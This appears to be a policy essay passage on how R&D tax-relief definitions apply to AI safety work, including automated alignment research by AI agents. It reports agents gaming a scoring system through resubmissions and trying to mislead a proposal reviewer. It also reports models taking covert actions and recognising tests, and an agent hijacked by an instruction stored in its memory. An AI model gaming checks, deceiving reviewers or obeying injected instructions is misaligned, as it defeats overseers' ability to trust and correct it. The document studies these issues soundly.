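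For a statistician, this is the right outcome, because the company did research and leaving it out of the national total would understate how much research the country does. It may still be a poor use of a safety subsidy. The public does benefit, since the company's agents are now less likely to cause harm, including to people who never paid for them. But the Treasury's argument for research relief depends on benefits to others, and much of that benefit comes from knowledge they can use. The company has kept its knowledge to itself, so under the UK rule the other four developers could also claim relief for discovering the same flaw.

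Publishing a finding helps other researchers even when the finding is unwelcome. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Schreiber and Goldstein's low count of affected models and accepts it as a limit on its own claims. If a company had done the replication and kept the results private, the later researchers would have had one less reason for caution.

Still, a government should not require publication in every case for work to count as research. A precise account of how to get past a monitor is useful to attackers until every developer has fixed the flaw. ARI's proposal allows for this by letting companies withhold what they must for security, but companies have an interest in reading that exception broadly, because a report that would help an attacker would often also help a competitor. Navaie suggests four levels of disclosure, to reconcile openness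 with commercial confidentiality and the danger of releasing hazardous information, and a procedure for judging the hazards. Under such a scheme, the laboratory with the flawed monitor might give its full report to the other four developers and an outside reviewer, and publish only a general warning.

A duty to disclose findings belongs in the conditions of the subsidy, not in the definition of research. ARI's credit would come on top of existing research incentives, so a company that preferred secrecy could forgo the safety credit and still claim the ordinary relief. With a 25 percent credit, secrecy would cost the company £500,000 on a £2 million project. Some companies would accept that loss to protect a lead over their competitors, but the government would at least not be paying extra for safety knowledge that nobody else could use.

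## Creative and systematic work

A company can produce new and transferable knowledge without having an original idea. When it runs a standard set of safety tests on a new model, for example, the scores are new and any colleague could repeat the tests. The creativity criterion excludes such work. It has become harder to apply since the manual's 2015 edition, because the OECD ties creativity to people, and AI systems now propose and test research ideas.

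### Why R&D needs a researcher

In paragraph 2.17 of the manual, the OECD requires a project to aim at new concepts or ideas that improve on existing knowledge. This excludes routine changes to a product, such as adding new attack phrases to a chatbot's blocklist. A new method for a routine task can count, so an engineer who devises a way to predict future attack phrases may be doing R&D. The OECD also accepts new uses of available techniques as creative.

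Because routine changes are excluded from R&D, the OECD infers that "a human input is inherent to creativity in R&D" and that every R&D project therefore needs a researcher's contribution. Chapter 5 of the manual defines researchers as professionals who conceive or create new knowledge, which distinguishes them from the technicians and support staff who may also work on a project.

Statisticians can also identify R&D by the presence of researchers. In its table of questions for identifying projects, the OECD treats an activity as implicitly meeting all five criteria if it involves researchers "working as researchers". The qualification matters because hiring someone with a doctorate to handle customer complaints does not make that work R&D.

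Excluding routine work rules out research done entirely by machines only if machines can do nothing but routine work. That was a fair assumption about most companies' software in 2015, but it is no longer true of AI research.

### Agents that choose their own methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do a common kind of safety research. The work came partly from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The agents had to find training methods that would correct ten failures:

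| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Asserts, under pressure, something that contradicts its own knowledge |
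| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five read the survey and the results so far, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it. After a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program scored the result.

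The score measured the share of the possible improvement over the untrained model that a method achieved. If a model answered honestly in 40 percent of test cases before training and 55 percent afterwards, the method gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 percent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this score across three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. The evaluator also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

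On all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that they had never seen.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

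Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, and taking a maximum favours lucky results. The researchers therefore treat the contest less as a direct comparison than as evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

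A more informative experiment compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction. Having a person choose the starting point made no measurable difference to performance. This does not show that human ideas are useless, because both groups had access to the same human literature.

It is less clear whether the agents were creative in the OECD's sense. For each failure, they tended to settle on one approach, usually the one most common in the literature. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier published work. But another AI model rated the human ideas as no more novel. It gave the agents' winning methods 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, against 36 and 41 for the human ideas. When the researchers made agents discard proposals that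 were not novel enough, the agents' scores rose to 64 and 66. In a separate behavioural audit, the more novel method did much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

In a smaller study, the team had Claude Sonnet 5 correct all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on alignment, while the released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. Here the agent could write training data but not propose new training methods, so people had already decided what kind of solution to look for.

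### How much research Claude leads

AI-run research now also happens outside such studies. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of the company's own research AI performs. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. It did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

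Anthropic produced the figure itself, with Claude's help. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

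The closest thing to an outside check is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It addresses a different question, which is how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

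The human-input rule may matter more for safety research than for the rest of Anthropic's work. In one week of July, safety research used about 6 percent of the company's computing power for AI research and development, but about 12 percent of the portion used for AI-driven work. One week is a small sample, and Anthropic warns that computing power is an imperfect measure of effort.

### How much human input is enough

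On the most lenient reading of paragraph 2.17, a researcher need only set the question, since the OECD requires a researcher's contribution but does not specify its size. Setting the question can also demand expertise. Chen and colleagues chose the failures, validated the benchmarks and forbade the agents to copy a stronger model's answers. Choosing several benchmarks helped the research succeed, because agents that optimised only one made improvements that did not carry over to new tests.

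Choosing goals also seems to be where people still have an advantage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, in both engineering and research. It describes deciding which problems are worth working on as a job for the company's most senior employees.

But a sales manager who asks for a chatbot that flatters customers less has also set a question. If that were enough, the rule would exclude almost nothing. The lenient reading therefore works only if the person sets the question as a researcher, for example by deciding what evidence would show that the chatbot had stopped flattering customers without becoming rude.

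The OECD's heading for this criterion refers to original concepts and hypotheses, so a stricter inspector could require a person to supply them. In Chen's study, the agents supplied most of them. Under this reading, the 30 runs that began with a human idea could count as R&D while the other 30 could not, which would be odd because the two groups performed about equally well and left the same kinds of records.

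It would also be cheap to satisfy. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so an idea that took a full eight hours cost $1,200. Five agents working for 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each, cost $960, not counting the processors or the literature survey. A company could buy one human idea per run, let the agents abandon it after a fair trial, and claim relief for all the work that followed.

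The better argument for human involvement is that somebody has to notice when the research is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau et al., 2026) argues that automated research could produce compelling results with serious errors that neither people nor agents detect, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work, because many alignment tasks are hard to supervise. Chen's agents worked on failures that benchmarks could measure, and the researchers warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research. The risk of undetected errors is a reason to require a competent reviewer, but not to require that a human supply the initial idea, since that does little to catch later errors.

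Statisticians could also treat the rule as out of date and ask only whether the concept was original and not obvious, whoever or whatever produced it. This would repair the gap in the OECD's inference, but they would lose their convenient sign. By August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, so the number of human researchers would become a less and less useful measure of how much research took place. Inspectors would also have to judge originality directly, and Chen's agents alone produced 1,601 methods.

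For now, the lenient reading fits the text best and gives sensible results. A person still prompts and supervises the work that Claude "leads", so that work can qualify if a researcher framed the problem. Once an AI system chooses its own research questions, the OECD will have to change the rule or exclude work that would clearly count if a person had done it. A government writing a new safety subsidy could avoid the problem by leaving human authorship out of its definition and requiring a qualified person to review the results.

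### The routine search in the UK Guidelines

A British inspector does not face this choice. In example D1 of the Guidelines, DSIT counts the routine computer search for new drugs as R&D because of its purpose, regardless of who or what chose the method.

The same reasoning could support the case for Chen's agents. The advance would be a model that resists flattery or disguised requests without losing its other abilities, and the agents' tests would help determine whether a given kind of training can produce one. The company would still have to show that a competent professional could not readily have found the answer, which is harder to judge if that professional can ask an AI assistant.

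Paragraph 14 of DSIT's guidelines also excludes "improvements, optimisations and fine-tuning" that do not materially affect the underlying technology. Fine-tuning here means minor adjustment, not the AI training procedure of the same name. An agent's work could qualify if it trained a model in a new way, but might not if it tried a published training method with forty slightly different settings.

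The Frascati Manual allows more use of routine methods than paragraph 2.17 suggests. Data processing is not R&D by itself, but the manual's examples of novelty include systematic testing of a known chemical reaction to see whether it can yield a molecule considered improbable in the literature. Routine tests can therefore qualify if the idea behind them is original. The main difference is that a drug search needs a researcher with an original idea under the manual, while under the Guidelines it needs an uncertainty that an expert could not readily resolve.

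### Plans, budgets and records

According to the OECD, anyone checking whether a project is systematic should be able to identify its purpose and source of funding and find its plan and records. A large project usually has its own staff and money, but a small one can qualify if an employer has given one or more people a specific practical problem to solve and at least one of them is a researcher.

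Chen's agents would meet most of this standard more easily than many people do. They had a fixed amount of time and computing power. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results and could not edit the description afterwards. The system stored the code and score of every method, and a monitor rejected descriptions that left out details needed to repeat the work.

Good records do not guarantee good research. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score through random variation. Such resubmissions can be planned, budgeted and fully recorded, yet add nothing to knowledge. In eight of the 39, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposal. A company that relies on records its agents wrote should therefore be able to support them with evidence beyond the agents'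 own account. In this study, that evidence included the code and a later check of the agents' reasoning.

### A discovery nobody planned

Safety researchers often learn something important by accident, which seems to conflict with a criterion that requires a plan. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and were surprised to find that it talked about harming people. This effect, called emergent misalignment, has since become a research topic.

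Most of the work around the discovery was nonetheless deliberate. Someone had to assemble the insecure code, choose a model and pay for the training. After noticing the strange answers, the team could plan new experiments to test how general the effect was, as it did with its preregistered questions. It chose the main questions after the fact, which was less systematic, but that choice can still belong to an R&D project if the researchers record how they made it.

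The first observation is harder to classify. The OECD defines an R&D activity as the sum of actions that people deliberately undertake to generate new knowledge, and coming across a strange answer is not such an action. The observation itself costs almost nothing, so a tax claim depends on whether the spending that led to it was already part of a research project. If it was, the spending counts even though the project was looking for something else.

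Suppose instead that a company spends £40,000 adapting a coding assistant for a bank by a well-known method. During final checks, a tester notices that the assistant has started to express contempt for its users. The £40,000 paid for product engineering, and the discovery does not turn that work into R&D. If the company then gives two researchers £150,000 to find the cause, their work can qualify. The result would be similar in the UK, where DSIT treats R&D as starting when work to resolve the uncertainty begins and counts the scientific planning of that work as R&D.

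The week in between is harder to classify, because the tester tries other prompts out of curiosity and keeps no notes. That work probably doesn't meet the systematic criterion, even if it produces the best idea of the investigation. A laboratory could avoid this by setting aside a small budget to follow up strange results and asking a researcher to log each attempt, which would give it a plan for investigating surprises without having to predict them.

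Large developers already have systems that find such surprises. Raj reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week and passes about 50 of the most urgent to people. Running the monitor is an ordinary operation, but R&D can begin when one of those 50 transcripts shows behaviour that nobody can explain and a researcher sets out to explain it.

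## Uncertainty about the outcome

Trying to explain behaviour that nobody can explain clearly has an uncertain outcome. So does much of a frontier AI company's work on its next product, such as training a larger model or making it answer faster. The uncertainty criterion therefore excludes little at such a company unless an inspector asks exactly what is unknown and to whom.

### Aim, cost and time

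In paragraph 2.18 of the manual, the OECD describes several kinds of uncertainty. At the start of a project, nobody can say precisely what kind of outcome it will have, or how much money and time it will take. The team may not know whether it can achieve its objectives at all. People broadly accept this uncertainty in basic research, where a project may rule out some competing hypotheses but not others.

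A project can meet the uncertainty criterion solely because no one knows what resources it will need. The OECD allows for this in its general description of R&D and uses it as the example when explaining experimental development. Read literally, the criterion covers almost any software project. A company that connects a chatbot to a hospital's booking system may not know whether the job will take three months or eight. That work would meet the uncertainty criterion, although the novelty criterion would still exclude it.

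The OECD seems to apply a stricter standard when it compares prototypes. It counts building a model to test a technical concept that may well fail as R&D, but not building a pre-production unit to obtain a certificate. The team seeking the certificate may worry about the deadline and the cost, but it expects the product to work.

The UK wording is stricter throughout. Under paragraph 13 of the DSIT Guidelines, which HMRC reproduces for its staff, uncertainty exists when a competent professional cannot readily find out or deduce whether something is possible, or how to achieve it in practice. The hospital project would fail this test because the engineers know how to do the work and are unsure only how long it will take.

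Paragraph 14 excludes fine-tuning in the everyday sense of small adjustments, but the machine-learning procedure may or may not qualify as R&D. *CIRD81960*, the tax authority HMRC's staff guidance on software, accepts fine-tuning as R&D only if it brings a genuine and non-trivial improvement in the underlying technology. The Australian government's guidance comes closer to the machine-learning sense. According to Gliddon (2026), in *Govt issues guide on R&D Tax Incentive eligibility for AI-related work*, it treats adjusting a model's parameters as unlikely to qualify when experts know that the adjustment will solve the problem and understand its effect well.

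Under that approach, training a chatbot further to follow a company's house style would not count. Training it further to remove a tendency to deceive might count, because researchers often cannot predict what else such training will change, as the discovery of emergent misalignment showed.

### Uncertain to an expert

A bank's web developers may not know how to stop a chatbot from obeying instructions hidden in an email. Under the UK test, this does not count as uncertainty if a specialist in AI security could readily supply the answer.

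HMRC does not define "competent professional", but it expects one to know the relevant principles, be aware of the current state of knowledge and have a recognised record of success. Having worked in the field is not enough. Officials told tax advisers in March 2026 that the expert should also have evidence of each quality ready when asked, according to HMRC's *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes* (2026). The expert has to explain without jargon why the work goes beyond public knowledge. HMRC gives the expert's opinion weight but does not treat it as conclusive.

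Requiring a record of success is awkward in AI safety because some of the main problems are still unsolved. For example, no one can show that they have built a series of agents that never deceive their users. For such a problem, the best available expert is probably someone who has made progress on related problems and can explain why the published methods fall short.

A more practical sign of uncertainty, given in HMRC's software guidance, is that computer scientists have documented the problem as a subject of research in papers from the same period. Safety researchers can often show this easily because they publish so much about what they cannot yet do. However, HMRC warns that a project that would have qualified in an earlier year may not qualify now, because the solution has since become available or easy to deduce. For example, a defence against a particular attack could be an open problem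 in one accounting period and freely available in the next.

### When the parts work but the system may not

The Guidelines include "system uncertainty", which arises from the complexity of a system rather than from doubt about its components. In DSIT's example, the characteristics of each chip in an electronic device are fixed, but engineers may not know how best to combine the chips to get a particular effect. Combining standard technologies can therefore count as R&D, unless a competent professional could readily deduce how to make them work together.

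An AI agent raises the same problem. A company might combine a language model, a web browser, a memory where the agent stores notes, and a monitor that checks the agent's reasoning, each of which may have passed its own tests. But if the agent picks up a malicious instruction from a website, saves it as a note and acts on it the next day, its reasoning may show only that it is following its own notes. Finding a design that detects such an attack without blocking the normal use of memory could involve system uncertainty.

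HMRC expects the company to explain why established methods of assembly would not work. If the monitor's supplier publishes instructions for connecting it to this kind of memory, and following them solves the problem, the company has done ordinary integration, however many components it used.

The comparison with chips also understates the difficulty, because an engineer can look up how a chip behaves, while the developer of a language model often cannot say how it will respond to an unusual input. A company that builds an agent may therefore be uncertain about both the agent and its most important component, the model. As a result, uncertainty is easier to find in AI work than in most engineering, even when the work has no research purpose.

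### An unknown result and an unknown method

The OECD treats routine blood tests as ordinary medical practice, even though the doctor who orders one does not know what it will show. It counts a special programme of blood tests for patients taking a new drug as R&D. The routine test tells the doctor about one patient through results that doctors already know how to interpret, while the special programme helps researchers learn what the drug does.

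The result of a standard safety test on a new AI model is unknown in the same sense. Say a company sends the model 500 harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. Nobody knows beforehand whether it will refuse 480 or 499. But the company knows how to run the test, roughly what it will cost and how to interpret the result. If an unknown result were enough to meet the uncertainty criterion, nearly every measurement would qualify, since people rarely measure what they already know.

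Testing a new model is R&D, like testing a new drug, when the model is based on an untested idea. If researchers have trained it by a new method and use the 500 requests to find out whether the method works, the test serves the same purpose as the blood tests in the drug programme. If the company has trained the model by its usual method and is checking it before release, the same test is closer to a medical check, which is not R&D.

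The Australian rules show why the wording needs care. They require a core R&D activity to have an outcome that nobody can know or determine in advance, and that requirement alone would cover the refusal count. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources narrows it in its guidance, *Artificial intelligence-related activities and the R&D Tax Incentive*, by looking for a "technical hurdle" that only experiments based on a hypothesis can resolve.

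The department illustrates the difference with a workplace chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. In one example, a company compares existing products and tutorials, chooses a combination and is confident it can fix any bugs. This work doesn't require an experiment. In another example, which can be core R&D, the chatbot handles long documents badly, and researchers have proposed new ways of dividing them into sections. Others have tested these methods only on artificial data, and experts cannot predict how well they will work on real documents. The company runs the new methods and the existing one on the same documents and questions, and finds that several of its assumptions were wrong.

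In the second case the company does not know how to reach its goal, and it learns something when its hypothesis fails. It also does not need a frontier model. A team can face real technical uncertainty when building a modest product, and may face none when building a much more advanced one if it only has to follow instructions.

### Four projects at a frontier company

DSIT adds a sentence to paragraph 13 that extends the criterion to a lot of product work. According to DSIT, uncertainty will often arise from turning something already shown to be feasible into something "cost-effective, reliable and reproducible". This describes much of what engineers at an AI company do after a research team shows them a promising demonstration.

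Four projects that the same company might run in the same year show how far the criterion can separate them.

| Project | What is unknown at the start | Likely answer under the UK test |
|---|---|---|
| Train a larger model by a settled method | What the model will be able to do, and perhaps whether training will stay stable at that size | Uncertain only where the method itself may fail |
| Halve a model's response time without loss of quality | Whether and how engineers can do it | Uncertain if known techniques are not enough |
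| Train a model to be honest by a new method | Whether the method works, and whether its effects last outside the tests | Uncertain |
| Fit a known filter to a new model | How many requests it will wrongly block or allow | Not uncertain unless the filter fails in a way that experts cannot readily fix |

The response-time project most strongly suggests that uncertainty does not separate research from product engineering. In its example of an app that lets fans drive in a live motor race, HMRC counts new approaches to reducing delay and power use on mobile devices as an advance. *Experimenting with AI*, by the accountancy firm HaysMac, gives a closer parallel, in which a company tries to cut the computing its AI customer assistant needs while keeping the same quality and speed. HaysMac considers the work more likely to qualify because no solution was readily available. The product does not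 have to perform better, because DSIT accepts that lower-performance audio equipment can represent an advance if new technology makes it cheaper.

The response-time project and the honesty project can both meet the uncertainty criterion because nobody knows how to get either result until someone has tried. The response-time project would not meet it if engineers only had to install a published program that speeds up models, and neither would an honesty project that only repeated a published method with a known effect.

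Of the four projects, the criterion normally excludes only the filter, although the filter's purpose is safety. DSIT does not regard moving existing technology into a new context as an appreciable improvement if the move needs only minor or routine changes. The engineers may have to adjust the filter's threshold and measure its errors, but they know how to do both. The criterion would no longer exclude the project if, for instance, the new model could pass instructions through images without the filter detecting them, and nobody knew how to correct this.

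### How predictable training is

The training run is the most expensive of the four, and whether it is uncertain depends partly on how well developers can predict its result. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success. The company wanted to predict the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, before training had finished. It fitted a curve to much smaller models:

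L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the amount of computing used, c is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, and a and b are estimated from the data. Because b is negative, the removable part shrinks as computing grows. If b were −0.05, for example, 10,000 times as much computing would reduce that part by about 37 percent. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss accurately from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most one thousandth of the computing.

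Loss is an average, however, and users care more about particular abilities, which are harder to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined existing data and found that performance on specific tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

Researchers have since become better at predicting the results of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 processor-hours to compare training methods. They found that performance under stable methods followed an S-shaped curve, and used such a curve to predict the outcome of a run that took 100,000 processor-hours.

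Side effects remain much less predictable. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, three models developed emergent misalignment with one random seed but not with the other, so even a team that knew the model, the data and the method could not have been sure of the result.

A company could exploit these differences by choosing how to describe the goal of a training run. The outcome looks highly uncertain if the stated goal is a model that can work alone for a week, but if it is a lower loss, the company's own curves may show that it knew roughly what would happen. In either case, the team may be using the same settled method and only waiting to see what the model can do, much as a lab waits for the result of a routine blood test, even though the run costs far more.

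The manual's wording makes it easier to claim for such a run than the UK's, because the kind of outcome is hard to determine in advance. A British company would need to identify something it did not know how to do, such as keeping training stable across more processors than anyone has publicly described using, and could then claim for work that tried to resolve this. HMRC could reasonably ask whether the power for the whole run served that purpose, or whether the engineers solved the problem in the first week and spent the remaining two months making a product.

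### A safety method that might not have worked

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, September 2025) shows what real uncertainty can look like for the honesty project. The study came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation. "Scheming" means that an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Because a system that schemes would try to hide it, the researchers measured what they called covert actions, which are more visible and include secretly breaking a rule and deliberately doing badly on a test.

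Researchers tried to reduce covert actions with deliberative alignment, which trains a model to learn a set of written principles and reason about them before it acts. Here the principles forbade covert actions and deception. The researchers then tested the models in 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that were deliberately unlike the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in OpenAI's o3 model, and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in the smaller o4-mini.

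A competent professional could not have deduced these figures from the method. The models might have learned rules that applied only to situations like those in the training, or learned to hide their actions better. The second is still difficult to rule out. The models often wrote in their reasoning that someone might be testing them, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

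Schoen and colleagues also gave a model a hidden goal before training it with the method. The training largely stopped the model from pursuing that goal, but the model still misbehaved in response to further attempts to provoke it. Much of the analysis depended on the models reasoning in readable English, which future models may not do.

Engineers who halve a response time can confirm it by timing the system, but Schoen's team obtained a lower number without being sure what it meant. In the UK, R&D ends when the company resolves the uncertainty or stops trying, so a company could claim for this kind of safety research for a long time without ever reaching the end. This is reasonable if each stage tries something new, such as a way to prevent a model from recognising a test. It would be less reasonable if the company ran the same 26 evaluations on every new model and cited the unsolved problem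 of scheming each time, because the method would already be known even though the result was not.

An inspector could make the criterion more useful by asking the company to write down, before the work starts, a claim that the experiment could prove false and why public knowledge does not settle it. A general statement that AI is unpredictable would then no longer be enough. For the honesty project, the claim might be that training on written principles reduces deception even when a model does not suspect a test. The company would struggle to write such a claim for the filter. The response-time project would still pass, as it should, because the engineers do not know whether their idea will work.

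### If an AI assistant knows the answer

In 2026, a competent professional who asks an AI assistant a technical question often gets working code within minutes. If "readily deducible" includes what the professional can deduce with such help, less software work counts as uncertain than a few years ago.

*AI, Low Code and UK R&D Tax Relief* (2026), by the research tax consultancy ABGI UK, argues that the statutory definition of R&D has not changed but the baseline has. Some work that seemed exploratory in 2018 is now routine, because free models, published components and AI coding assistants can supply much of the answer. HMRC similarly warns that what was once uncertain may now be easy to resolve.

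The US research tax credit requires uncertainty about whether a company can develop or improve a product, by what method, or with what design. In *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), two advisers from the accounting firm KPMG suggest that AI moves this uncertainty instead of removing it. They describe a developer who no longer struggles to write a database query but has to find out which of three AI-generated designs will handle unpredictable demand. They acknowledge that no guidance or case law yet covers the question.

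The KPMG advisers are right that code generated in seconds can still leave a difficult question about the whole system. They are less convincing when they suggest that a developer could relabel a report of a page crash as a "failed experiment" and record the hypothesis that the AI's code would work. If any competent programmer could fix the crash in an hour, relabelling the report does not make the outcome uncertain. Both firms also sell advice on such claims, so they have an interest in concluding that companies can still qualify if they document their work well.

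Patent law has a similar dispute. An invention is not patentable if it would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Baker Botts' *Patent Obviousness in the AI Era* explains that some people argue AI should raise the level of skill that US patent law assumes, which would make more inventions obvious, while others disagree. Vorys' *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool* reports that US patent officials still follow the case law, have kept the conventional standard for their own AI models, and do not assume that the skilled person uses a wide-ranging AI tool.

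HMRC has not settled whether, for tax purposes, a solution that an AI assistant would have given counts as readily deducible. When an adviser asked whether companies should search with a large language model to establish the baseline, officials answered that they require no particular method of gathering evidence and leave the choice to the competent professional.

The most workable test of uncertainty is what the professional still has to do after the assistant replies. If an engineer asks how to connect a filter to a chatbot, receives a program and confirms in ten minutes that it works, the solution was readily deducible. If she asks how to stop an agent from hiding failed tasks, the assistant may list five plausible methods. Even if the best method is on the list, the outcome is still uncertain, because she does not know which methods work, if any, and may need months of experiments to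 find out.

The outcome is still uncertain when an AI agent runs the experiments. Chen and colleagues' agents had to try many training methods to find the ones that worked. A professional who uses such agents has commissioned research, not deduced the answer. The work may cost much less than it would with human researchers, which would reduce the tax relief because there would be less spending to claim for.

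Uncertainty also depends on which assistant the professional has. The UK baseline is public knowledge, so a problem remains uncertain even if one laboratory's unreleased model can solve it. Once anyone can buy access to that model, an inspector has a good reason to ask whether the company tried it. Coding problems will probably lose their uncertainty sooner than many safety problems, because a programmer can often check code by running it, while Schoen's team could not tell from a low rate of covert actions whether the models had become more honest or better at recognising a test.

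## Where research ends and product engineering begins

A project can also stop being research while it is still running, once the uncertainty is gone. Work on a safeguard may begin with a question that no expert can answer, and two years later the safeguard may be a component that checks every conversation with a chatbot. The research stops somewhere in between, although the same engineers may still be working under the same project name. The OECD and DSIT both have rules for finding that point, and both allow research to start again later.

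### Experimental development as one stage

In paragraph 2.34 of the manual, the OECD warns against confusing experimental development with "product development", which covers everything from the first idea to the sale. Experimental development is at most one stage of that process, and some companies bring products to market without it. Engineers at this stage test general knowledge for a specific use and learn something new, and the stage ends when the work stops meeting the five criteria. For example, a car maker that tests whether an unfamiliar technology suits its next model is doing experimental development, because the tests may fail.

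The Frascati Manual normally counts designing, building and testing a prototype as R&D. For instance, a company developing a pump for corrosive liquids may need several prototypes to test with different chemicals, and can use each failure to improve the design. The R&D ends once the company has made the necessary changes and the tests have gone well. Building more copies to meet a temporary need does not count, even if research staff do it.

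Under the Frascati Manual, a pilot plant counts as R&D while the company runs it mainly to gather data and experience, even if the company sells the output. Once the plant becomes an ordinary production unit, it no longer counts, whatever the company calls it. The same reasoning would apply to a filter that a company tries on a tenth of its customers' conversations. The company could charge those customers as usual, but it couldn't leave the filter in place for three years and still claim it as a research trial.

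Trial production, the first run of full-scale manufacturing, counts as R&D only if it involves full-scale testing followed by further design and engineering. Adjusting automatic welding equipment to run as fast as possible does not count, and neither does trouble-shooting, which usually means finding a fault and making a minor change. But if a technical problem appears after a product has gone into production, and solving it takes new research, the OECD counts the work as "feedback" R&D.

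Similarly, a software project counts as R&D if completing it requires a scientific or technological advance. Routine debugging counts only if it is done before experimental development ends. A commercial project that combines available technologies may also include unplanned R&D if the technologies don't work together smoothly.

The OECD says the cut-off is hard to define precisely and leaves it to "engineering judgement". In its example, a fighter bomber has already flown, but engineers may need up to ten more airframes while they integrate it into an air-defence system. Much of this integration is experimental development because nobody has combined these parts this way before. Once the system works, operational trials are not R&D unless they reveal a problem that takes new research to solve.

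When an expensive prototype will also be put to ordinary use, the OECD counts as R&D only the extra cost due to its experimental nature. The first icebreaker of a new line, for example, may be both an experiment and a working ship. By the same logic, a company that tries a new safety method on a frontier model it also intends to sell could count what the method added to the cost of training, but not the whole training run.

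### Tests that can change the design

To decide where R&D ends, DSIT relies more on whether uncertainty remains than on what a stage is called. In HMRC's text of the Guidelines, work on a prototype is generally R&D until the company has made the changes that testing showed were needed and checked that they work. In one example, a company hands out copies of a finished DVD player to consumers, and some complain about the noise. Handing out the players is not R&D, and neither is a routine adjustment to make them quieter. R&D resumes if the company has to make substantial changes and an expert could not readily say how to make them.

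HMRC's *How to identify qualifying R&D activities (part 4)* gives another example, in which R&D ends on a specific day. A chemical company finds in routine quality testing that its new engine-oil additive does not perform as expected, and its engineers cannot tell why. They schedule 20 days of trials on the production plant and solve the problem on day 12. Those 12 days qualify as R&D, but the remaining eight, spent fine-tuning the process and testing it against manufacturing standards, do not.

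Much safety work is testing, so the most important rule may be one in HMRC's software guidance. HMRC accepts testing as R&D if its purpose is to feed back into development, but not if the uncertainty has already been resolved and the company only wants to validate that the product works. HMRC explicitly applies this distinction to security testing, some of which only confirms what the developers already expect.

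A company is doing R&D if it puts 5,000 harmless questions to a chatbot to learn which of three filter designs wrongly blocks the fewest. The same test does not count as R&D if the company has already chosen a design and only needs a figure for the release document. The test still doesn't count if it unexpectedly shows that the filter blocks half of all questions about gardening, though redesigning the filter in response might.

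A company could try to claim release tests as R&D by arguing that each one may influence the next version, which is nearly always true. HMRC limits that argument by requiring a direct link between the uncertainty and the claimed work. An inspector can ask which design decision depended on the test result, and what the engineers would have changed if the result had been worse.

### A £10 million filter

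Suppose a company spends £10 million on a filter that stops a chatbot from giving weapons-related answers. The figures in this example are illustrative.

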